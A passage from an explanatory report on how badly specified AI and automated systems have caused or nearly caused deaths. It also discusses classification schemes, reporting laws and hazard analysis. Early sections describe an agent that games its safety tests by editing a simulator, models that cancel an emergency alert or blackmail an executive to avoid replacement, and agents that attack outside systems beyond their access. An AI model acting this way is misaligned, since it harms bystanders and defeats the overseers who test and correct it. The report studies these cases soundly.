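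That is a lot of information about human preferences, but a large training set could conceivably hold it. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be too large to meet, because describing even one outcome in full might take terabytes and a safe plan might need millions or billions of alternatives. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem gives a reason for concern but does not show how concerned to be. The theorem's basic form also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and people's values are surely more regular than that.

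In Marklund and colleagues' main example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve its score but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who thought of both tricks could forbid them, but Marklund and colleagues argue, much as Yudkowsky did, that there are too many possible tricks to list.

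They also prove that weaker optimisation can make an imperfect objective useful, as happened with the gentler Outcome Pump. Their theory covers objectives that designers fix in advance. They leave open whether it applies to systems that stop learning before release, as many current ones do.

### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a conference in London a drone that he said the Air Force had trained in simulation. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to fire. According to Robinson and Bridgewater, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Hamilton said the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". He said that when its trainers took away points for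 killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

The story spread quickly, but it was wrong. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* records that on June 2 the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes the Air Force's denial that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton agreed that the experiment had never happened, but still called the outcome plausible.

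Other experts doubted that. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said the drone incident couldn't have happened as described. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, said surprising behaviour in trained systems usually comes from following directions literally or finding a loophole in the reward. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing.

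Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator vetoes three. A drone that obeys scores 7, and one that kills the operator first scores 10. If the drone loses 20 points for killing the operator, that plan scores −10, but destroying the tower still scores 10. These attacks can raise the score only if the drone can fire without approval. Robinson and Bridgewater write that the human gave the final decision, and if the drone needed a "yes" each time, killing the operator would gain it no points.

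The drone would also have to discover the strategy, by trial and error or by planning, in a simulation that let it shoot its own operator. This is possible, but it requires several poor design choices at once. Awarding points only for approved strikes would remove the benefit of attacking the operator or the tower, although a sufficiently capable system might then try to persuade the operator to approve more strikes.

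The points also reward a means instead of an end, since an air force destroys missile sites mainly to protect its aircraft. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple model, that even a small reward for an intermediate step can cause severe misalignment. In the model, a system earns nothing for a long time after it reaches its final goal. If the reward for the intermediate step is a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, the system scores best by staying at that step and never reaching the goal.

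### An alarm that a model could cancel

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) describes a simulation, run by Anthropic, in which a language model could let someone die. Each model managed email at a fictional company and was given a business goal. It then received information that an executive planned to replace it with a system that had a different goal. The executive became trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, which triggered an automatic call to the emergency services. The model could cancel the call, an option intended for false alarms. Most of the models tested canceled it in at least some runs.

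Lynch and colleagues called the set-up extremely contrived. They had removed most of the harmless options and presented the conflict directly to the model, so the results are little guide to how often a model would do this in real use. The models might also have treated the scenario as fiction, though a related test, in which models could blackmail an executive, gives some evidence against this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

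### Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

In most of these cases, the plan would have worked just as well if everyone had survived, but in others it depends on the harm.

| Case | What the plan needs | The harm is |
|---|---|---|
| Burning building | The mother's body far from the centre | A side effect |
| Paperclip maker | Land and raw materials | A side effect |
| Ocean clean-up | A fast chemical reaction | A side effect |
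| Factory and hospital | The hospital's electricity | A side effect |
| Cancer cure | People with tumours to test drugs on | A means |
| Drone | No more vetoes | A means |
| Emergency alert | The executive unable to replace the model | A means |

A single goal can lead an AI to kill people both as a side effect and to stop them from interfering. Bostrom writes that an AI built to make paperclips would resist any attempt to change its goal, so it would have a reason to stop people who tried, besides needing the land they live on. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect a superintelligence to kill people partly as a side effect of using the planet's resources for something else, and partly because people might interfere or build a rival.

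The difference affects how well safety barriers work. If a death is only a side effect, the system has no reason to defeat an alert operator or an independent brake, so these work as well as they would against any other fault. If the barrier is what keeps the score down, a better optimiser is more likely to find a way around it. Giving weight to the operator's life wouldn't have protected the tower.

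Harm chosen as a means to a goal has so far appeared only in stories and tests. Where the system's behaviour is well documented, none of the deaths in earlier sections were of this kind. Hitting Elaine Herzberg did not help Uber's car meet its objective, and MCAS had no representation of the passengers.

### Would a clever system know what people meant?

One objection is that a machine able to rebuild the planet would understand that nobody wanted this. Bostrom suggested in the same 2003 paper that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the intention behind a request. Summers Stay argued that safety depends on this kind of understanding. If a boy breaks a window with a baseball and his mother says "don't do that again", he has to work out that she doesn't mean "don't move your arms". Getting a machine to do this was a hard research problem in 2018, but language models now do it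 easily, and almost any of them could explain what is wrong with blowing up the building.

This is a good objection to reading the stories as predictions about machines that take words too literally, but it doesn't answer the concern about what a system is trained to pursue. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the burning building was about how complicated human values are, and so how much a superintelligence would need to value. He had never meant that a superintelligence couldn't understand those values. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers don't write a modern AI's goals into it but train it until it behaves well, so goal misgeneralisation can occur even if the specification is perfect.

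An incident in July 2026 provides unusually direct evidence that an AI model can recognise an action as harmful and still take it. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, one of Anthropic's Claude models attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had improved.

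### Would testing catch it first?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also object to the stories, arguing that nobody would give a system control over anything important before it had proved reliable at smaller jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, people would switch it off and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about systems that behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but they consider that risk speculative.

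They are probably right about crude literal-mindedness, but their argument is weaker against faults that appear only in rare conditions, which caused the real deaths. People trusted Uber's test cars and the Therac-25 partly because both had long records in ordinary conditions. However, engineers eventually corrected both, and the number of deaths stayed small.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports a limited case for correction. If people can keep updating the score and the robot doesn't waste resources, they can guarantee steady improvement by always having it work on whatever matters most at that moment. But the robot must not change the world faster than people can react or interfere with their ability to change the score. If it can waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

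In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) wrote that the harm AI does "is limited to power that we put directly in their control". That is no longer true. In another incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had given the agents access to those systems. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

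Neither incident hurt anyone or appears to have put lives at risk, so they aren't near misses in the sense used here. But they show that agents can get out of a test and attack outsiders while pursuing an assigned task. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether people could still correct a far more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to pass to AI slowly enough for people to notice mistakes, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure to be the last. Accidents that people survived and fixed can't settle this disagreement, because both pairs expect weaker systems to fail in ways that people can fix.

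## How such deaths are classified, counted and reported

Depending on the classification scheme, the crash in Tempe can count as the result of a badly chosen rule, a failure to recognise a pedestrian or a lapse by the operator. Researchers, engineers and regulators built their schemes for different purposes, and some deaths fit none of them. Classification also affects the totals, because counting deaths from badly specified tasks requires deciding which deaths qualify.

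### Where the technical fault lies

Amodei and colleagues distinguish harm caused by a wrong objective, by an objective that is impractical to check often, and by problems during learning. They consider the objective wrong if the harm would still happen with perfect learning and unlimited data.

By this test, the pneumonia model had a wrong objective rather than bad data, because more records of the same kind would not have corrected its mistake about asthma. ChatGPT's training on thumbs-up ratings fits better under objectives that are too hard to check, since OpenAI might have to follow a user for weeks to find out whether a reply helped.

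Trouble during learning includes damage a system does while it experiments and mistakes it makes in conditions unlike its training. The Uber software's failure to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road may belong in this category. The scheme is designed for systems that learn, so it has no obvious place for the Therac-25 or the Boeing 737 MAX's trim software.

### Who acted, and whether anyone expected it

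The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks by agent, intent and timing. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found enough detail to code 1,480 of them this way. In these frameworks, 42% of the risks come from AI systems and 38% from human decisions, while 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. These figures reflect what people have written about. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so it can't show which risks kill people most often.

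This scheme classifies a risk as intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. When a task is badly specified, the classification depends on whose expectation counts. The drone in Colonel Hamilton's story would expect to score more points by killing its operator, but its designers would not expect it to do so.

Choosing the agent is no easier. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, and they put those in a category called "other", along with unclear cases. Most of the documented deaths belong there, including the one in Tempe, where both the software and the operator failed. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether independent users of the scheme would classify the same risk the same way.

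A second part of the repository sorts risks by subject. It puts reward hacking under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which poorly describes a delivery robot that pursues exactly the goal its company gave it. The Tempe crash would more naturally go under "lack of capability or robustness". Someone looking for deaths from badly specified tasks would have to search both categories.

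### What outsiders can work out

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near harm from AI. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a scheme for recording each system's goal, its method and the technical failure behind the harm. News reports nearly always reveal the goal and often the method, but outsiders seldom know the exact cause. Annotators therefore look up earlier incidents with the same goal, draw on expert knowledge and mark each label as "known" or "potential".

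In the first 41 incidents, about 51% of the labels were only potential, and annotators listed an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident. The hospital-bed score in Minas Gerais shows why annotators may have to guess, because it is known to rank patients but its formula isn't public. An annotator might look up the American score that used cost as a proxy for illness and add "wrong proxy" as a potential cause. That would be a sensible guess, but the next annotator might treat it as a precedent, so early guesses could spread through the database.

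Few incidents have had this much attention. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 had been labelled under a different scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That scheme also records how much control a person had over the system: none at the time, the power to override it, or the choice of whether to follow its suggestion.

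### Malfunction, weak performance or a missing requirement

Car engineers use a distinction close to the one between malfunction and misspecification. One international standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. Another, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built, and it traces them to two origins:

- **Insufficient performance:** the technology can't do what the task requires, as when low sun blinds a camera.
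- **Insufficient specification:** the requirements omit a situation or handle it wrongly.

A weakness in performance or specification can stay hidden until a particular condition triggers it, such as a person crossing between junctions. In the Tempe crash, the system's failure to recognise Elaine Herzberg was a performance problem, and the rule that discarded her tracking history was a specification problem. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 must also consider foreseeable misuse, which would include an operator who stops watching the road.

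This scheme is the most useful for deciding what to repair, since a better camera won't fix a missing rule. But it requires access to the system's design, which the people who compile public databases rarely have.

### Counting deaths from news reports

Tuovinen presented a survey of fatal and near-fatal AI incidents at a conference in November 2025 and published it in April 2026. It draws on three collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers automation without AI, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Tuovinen searched mainly for words such as "death", "kill" and "suicide" and sorted the results into five categories:

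- robots, with more than 50 incidents, of which well over 30 involved autonomous vehicles and about 15 were military;
- essential services, such as software that sets staffing levels in a care home;
- hazardous guidance, such as navigation directions that led people to their deaths;
- recommendations, mostly on social media;
- conversational agents, including two chatbots suspected of driving someone to suicide.

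Tuovinen points out that the robot total is misleading. Many of the machines had no AI, because industrial robots usually follow conventional programs and surgeons control surgical robots remotely. Most of the vehicles were Teslas, and it was often unclear whether the driver had switched on Autopilot. One person did all the sorting, and Tuovinen calls the findings tentative.

They also went out of date quickly. Tuovinen consulted the databases in April 2025, the month Adam Raine died. Raine's parents did not sue OpenAI until August, so a search that spring could not have found his case.

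Even a complete list of news reports would not give a death rate, which also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Suppose one company's cars have 30 fatal crashes in 10 billion miles and another's have three in 100 million. The first company would have ten times as many crashes on the list but a tenth as many per mile.

The count of deaths is unreliable too, because some kinds of death are much more likely to make the news. If reporters cover 90% of deaths caused by driverless cars and 1% of those caused by hospital rankings, then ten driverless car deaths will produce nine entries, the same number as 900 deaths from hospital rankings.

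Databases also differ in what they include. The AI Incident Database's *About* page describes its first collection as intentionally broad, ranging from a car that killed a pedestrian to a trading algorithm that caused a market crash. The database's incident numbering passed 1,690 in September 2026, compared with about 1,000 incidents when Tuovinen searched it. New entries can involve human misuse or older events, so this increase of about 70% doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became. Four of the five newest entries on its front page that month concerned people misusing technology, and one of those four was about a Kansas police officer who tracked his wife, which had been in the news in 2022.

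The OECD's monitor starts from news events that carry AI-related tags. Language models then use a summary of each event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor can therefore cover far more news than volunteers could, but a summary is unlikely to show whether a driver had switched on Autopilot.

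*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) compares these databases with aviation, where investigators can establish what happened. It cites critics who say media reports contain too little information to help developers avoid repeating a mistake. The databases are still useful for finding cases and noticing new kinds of harm.

### What companies have to report

Laws that require companies to report deaths could fill some of these gaps. The OECD's non-binding definitions have influenced their wording. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and it classes the incident as serious if someone dies. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is closer to a near miss than to what engineers call a hazard.

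The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that it wants incident monitoring under the EU's AI Act to match the OECD's framework wherever possible. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to a death or certain other harms. A death can therefore qualify even if the system followed its specification exactly.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline after a death |
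|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A suspected causal link between a high-risk AI system and a death | 10 days |
| US order on automated vehicles | A fatal crash with the system in use within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days |
| US medical-device rules | A device may have caused or contributed to a death | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
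| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 72 hours |

NHTSA first issued the vehicle order in 2021 and lengthened the deadline for reporting serious crashes in 2025. The order is useful for counting because a company must report a crash whatever caused it, and so doesn't get to decide whether its software was at fault. But NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, so crash rates still depend on figures from companies such as Waymo.

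US medical-device reporting rules expressly cover deaths that result from inadequate design or user error, as well as from malfunctions. When the Therac-25 overdosed its first patients, the rules applied to manufacturers but not hospitals. Congress added hospitals in 1990. The rules still exclude a lot of hospital software. In 2016 Congress exempted programs that analyse past insurance claims to predict future use of care, which closely describes the score that used cost as a proxy for illness.

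California's law counts among critical safety incidents a death caused by loss of control of a frontier model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A suicide after months of flattering replies from a chatbot would probably not qualify, because the company had not lost control of the model in the law's sense and only one person died.

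Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a company has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. During its investigation, it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The families suing OpenAI could benefit from a similar rule, because testing what caused a reply may require the exact version of the model that produced it.

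### When the European duty starts

It is unclear whether Article 73 already applies, because sources give different start dates. Digital Policy Alert gives August 2, 2026 in *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives later dates in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*: December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

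The confusion comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most of their providers' duties, but Article 73 isn't in its new timetable. Most plausibly, Article 73 is formally in force but has nothing to apply to until the definition of a high-risk system takes effect. If so, no company has to report a death under it before December 2027. Systems on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

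Even then, the Act will not cover most deaths like those described so far. It excludes military systems and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. Deaths involving AI in medical devices fall under the EU's device rules instead. The bed-ranking software in Minas Gerais would have a better chance of being covered if a European hospital used it, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk.

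Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. The AI Office will also receive reports about high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

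### The cases compared

In the table below, "interaction" means that both people and the system contributed, and "intent" means what the designers or users expected. ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, so its categories apply to the other cases by analogy. The table leaves out timing because nearly all the real harm came after deployment. Uber's car was a partial exception, since it was still under development but already drove on public roads.

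| Case | Goal and method | Technical cause | Agent and intent | Engineering origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Driving; learned recognition and written rules | Wrong rules, perhaps unfamiliar conditions | Interaction, unintentional | Specification and performance | Investigation |
| Cruise, San Francisco (near miss) | Driving; learned recognition and written rules | Wrong rule, misread collision | Interaction, unintentional | Specification and performance | Company's recall notice |
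| Comma crashes | Driver assistance; learned | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Open investigation |
| Tesla, Katy | Driver assistance; learned | None found so far | Human, intent unclear | None found so far | Open investigation |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Adjusting trim; written rules | No learning | Interaction, unintentional | Specification, after a sensor malfunction | Investigation |
| Therac-25 | Radiation treatment; written rules | No learning | Interaction, unintentional | Malfunction | Study |
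| Pneumonia model (near miss) | Predicting deaths; learned | Wrong objective | Interaction, unintentional | Specification | Study |
| Care-management score | Choosing patients; learned | Wrong objective | Interaction, unintentional | Specification | Study; no deaths counted |
| UK liver score | Ranking patients; statistical model | Disputed | Human, disputed | Disputed | Study; deaths from the cap unmeasured |
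| Bed score, Minas Gerais | Ranking patients; method unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Allegation |
| ChatGPT and suicides | Conversation; trained partly on ratings | Objective too costly to check | Interaction, unintentional | Specification | Allegation |
| ChatGPT and drug advice | Conversation; trained partly on ratings | Objective too costly to check, or poor learning | Interaction, unintentional | Specification or performance | Allegation |
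| Instagram and Molly Russell | Ranking posts; learned | Wrong objective | Interaction, unintentional | Specification | Inquest |
| Patriot shootdowns | Identifying missiles; written criteria | No learning | Interaction, unintentional | Specification | Investigation, strongest for the Tornado |
| Minab school | Choosing targets; old database | None established for AI | Human, unintentional | Outdated data | Press reports |
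| Thought experiments, from the burning building to the drone | Various; imagined optimisers | Wrong objective | AI, unintentional | Specification | Hypothetical |
| Emergency-alert and trucking simulations | Office and fleet management; language models | Unclear | AI, unintentional | Unclear | Hypothetical (simulation) |

The 737 MAX is hard to classify because its trim software was so simple that many people wouldn't call it AI. Including it would greatly increase any total, since the two crashes killed 346 people. A fatal car crash typically kills one or two, so the MAX deaths would probably outnumber those from all the vehicle incidents Tuovinen found. Excluding it would make sense in a count of deaths from machine learning, but not in a study of badly specified tasks, because it is among the best-documented examples.

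The Therac-25 killed patients because its software malfunctioned, so those deaths do not belong in a count of deaths from misspecification.

The liver score is hard to classify because people disagree about its purpose, and more technical information wouldn't settle whether the five-year limit is a mistake.

The database entry for the building in Minab was apparently correct when someone wrote it, but was wrong once the building became a school. None of the schemes has a good category for a specification that goes out of date. "Insufficient specification" comes closest, but it suggests that the original designer left something out, whereas here nobody updated the entry.

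The emergency-alert simulation is the hardest case to classify. The models that cancelled the alert may have learned a bad goal in training, followed their business instructions too single-mindedly, or treated the scenario as fiction. Each explanation would put the case in a different category, and the models' behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

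## Finding the missing requirement before deployment

The difference between a malfunction and a missing requirement also matters before anyone dies, because engineers have to look for them in different ways. A requirement is the part of a specification that states something a system must do or must never do. If Nancy Leveson is right that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements and not from coding errors, engineers could check every line of code against the specification and still miss the cause of most of these accidents.

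### The evidence for Leveson's claim

In 1993 Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the origins of 209 safety-related software errors, 87 on the Voyager spacecraft and 122 on Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her paper of the same name, reports that in about half of them the software did something other than what the requirements called for. Lutz found that programmers made these errors mainly because they had misunderstood a requirement or never had it. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of these errors. Errors that didn't affect safety more often began later, in the design phase.

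Testers caught all 209 errors before the software went into use, so they may differ from the errors that go on to cause accidents. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software caused harm or a close call, mostly in spacecraft and aircraft. In 40% of them, the software had no code for the situation, usually because nobody had anticipated it. Only 16% were ordinary programming errors. Most of the others involved bad data, unexpected sensor readings, mistaken commands or faulty logic. These figures favour Leveson's view, although 40% is less than the "most" she claimed.

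By contrast, another NASA study, *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2016), analysed 2,500 problem reports from one large mission and found that coding faults caused almost half of the safety-critical failures. But it counted only departures from the mission's stated requirements, so its sample would tend to leave out the problems Leveson has in mind, where nobody had written the relevant requirement.

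Accident reports don't settle the matter either. Leveson found that several reports on spacecraft accidents attributed them to software but didn't cover how engineers had developed it. It is also easy to call something a missing requirement in hindsight. In 2007, F-22 fighters had a software failure when they first crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts anyone would have thought to write a requirement about the date line, and suggests a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem.

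Missing requirements are clearly common enough to be worth searching for, but this evidence doesn't show that they explain nearly all software accidents.

### Analysing an insulin pump

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for this search. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it mainly with aircraft brakes, but an automatic insulin pump is a simpler example. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software uses the readings to calculate how much insulin the pump should inject.

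Suppose the designers tell the software to keep glucose near 110 mg/dL and score it by the squared distance from that target. Readings of 50 and 170 then get the same penalty, 3,600. A reading of 170 is common after a meal, but someone at 50 may be confused and at risk of a seizure.

The analysis begins with losses, which are the outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. Here the main loss is the death or injury of the patient. Analysts then list the hazards, the states of the whole system that could lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. The pump has two obvious ones:

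- The patient has so much insulin in the body that glucose falls dangerously low.
- The patient goes without enough insulin for so long that the blood becomes acidic, a condition that can also kill.

"The sensor fails" doesn't belong on this list because it is one possible cause of a hazard, and starting from it would draw attention away from other causes. Analysts restate each hazard as a first safety requirement, such as "the system must not let glucose fall below 54", and write down what must happen if the system breaks it. These two hazards already show a fault in the score, because low glucose can become an emergency within minutes, while high glucose usually takes hours.

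The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A doctor sets the target and the dose limits. The patient reports meals and can stop the pump. The software commands doses, the pump injects them, and the sensor sends readings to both the software and the patient. Drawing the diagram can reveal gaps before any further analysis. In this example, the software receives no information about whether the patient is exercising or asleep.

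Analysts then consider four ways each command could create a hazard. The table shows an example of each for the software's command to inject insulin, with one possible cause and a requirement that would address it.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is missing | No insulin for hours while glucose is high | The software has lost the sensor signal and is waiting for a reading | If readings stop, return to a preset background dose and alert the patient |
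| It creates a hazard when given | A second full dose while the first is still working | The software calculates doses from current glucose alone | Subtract insulin that is still working from each new dose |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The dose for lunch arrives two hours after the patient ate | The patient forgot to report the meal | Reduce a late dose to allow for food already absorbed |
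| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A raised dose continues while the patient goes running | The software has no information about exercise | Cut the dose whenever glucose is falling fast, whatever the reason |

The case in the second row can kill a patient even if every part works. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL over four hours. At a reading of 210, the software correctly gives two units to bring it down to 110. An hour later the reading is still 185, because most of the insulin hasn't acted yet. The software calculates a gap of 75 and gives another 1.5 units. Together the two doses lower glucose by 175, to 35, which can cause a seizure or coma. A designer who knows about diabetes would expect this, and real pumps keep track of active insulin, but the instruction to stay near 110 doesn't require it.

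Every unsafe command in the analysis has to include its context, because "the software gives two units" can be harmless or deadly depending on what the patient has already received. Leveson and Thomas say their four categories are provably complete. This is plausible, because a command is either given or not given, and can otherwise go wrong only in its timing or duration. But the proof doesn't cover contexts, so an analyst who doesn't know that exercise lowers glucose could fill in all four categories and still leave out the runner.

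### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis usually look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out what would happen if each component failed. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. With either method, they would probably find a blocked insulin tube or a sensor that reads too high. They could easily miss the stacked doses, because the sensor, the software and the pump all worked as designed.

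Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the sensors also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

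A similar gap contributed to the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway in May 2016 while Autopilot was on. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) concludes from this that either the car must be able to detect crossing trucks, or drivers must be unable to use the system where missing one could be dangerous. The NTSB also faulted a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

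Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, plus many others, at lower cost. They helped create STPA, and their evidence is a collection of presentations from MIT workshops about it, so the claim needs independent support. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, states more cautiously that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything.

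Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists. Under that rule, Boeing might have looked harder at its assumption that pilots would counter MCAS, but the engineers could not have learned from it how slowly pilots would react.

### Putting numbers on the pump

Makers of medical devices generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. They identify the ways a device could expose someone to harm, estimate each risk, reduce the unacceptable ones and keep watching for new ones after the device goes on sale. The standard describes risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. It splits the likelihood in two:

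*chance of harm = chance of a hazardous situation × chance that the situation causes harm*

A "hazardous situation" in the standard is close to what this report calls a hazard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stacked doses cause a dangerous low once in every 1,000 days of use, and that one in 20,000 of these lows is fatal. With 100,000 users, the pump would cause 36,500 dangerous lows and about 1.8 deaths a year. Subtracting active insulin from each dose might reduce the lows to one in 50,000 days, or 730 a year. Expected deaths would then fall to about 0.04 a year, or one every 27 years.

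The second probability is often harder to estimate. People who are awake will usually notice the symptoms and eat something sugary, but people who are asleep may not. If most of the lows happen at night and one in 2,000 is fatal, the original pump would kill about 18 people a year instead of 1.8. Boeing's main mistake with MCAS also concerned this probability.

Estimating the first probability is also difficult when the fault lies in a requirement. A worn part may fail at random, but software that ignores active insulin will make the same mistake every time the conditions arise. The probability therefore depends on how often patients get into those conditions, which testing the software's reliability won't reveal. When manufacturers decide how carefully to develop a program, IEC 62304, a companion standard for medical software, has them assume that a software failure will happen. None of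 these calculations cover a situation that nobody has identified.

### Devices that change after approval

A pump that learns from its users creates a further problem, because the software doctors prescribe next year may differ from the software regulators reviewed. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception that lets manufacturers ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" and later make the changes it covers without another application.

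The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts for such a plan:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For the insulin pump, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the software every six months on data from more adults and release the new version if it caused no more dangerous lows than the old one in a fixed set of tests. The company couldn't use this plan to start treating small children.

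This approach is sensible because a new review for every update would discourage manufacturers from fixing known problems. But the tests in a plan come from the manufacturer's existing list of hazards. If the list leaves out exercise, each new version can pass the tests while becoming more dangerous for runners.

### Why testing can't replace the analysis

It may seem simpler to test a system for long enough to see whether it kills anyone. For rare deaths, this takes an enormous amount of testing. If a car causes *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *r*, this chance has to be 5% or less, which requires *rn* to be about 3:

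*miles needed without a death = 3 ÷ rate*

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Showing that a self-driving car has no higher a death rate takes about 275 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever an update changes how the car drives.

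Medical trials face the same difficulty. A trial that gives the pump to 300 people for six months provides 150 person-years of evidence. If nobody dies, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the pump kills no more than 2% of its users a year. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 person-years without a death.

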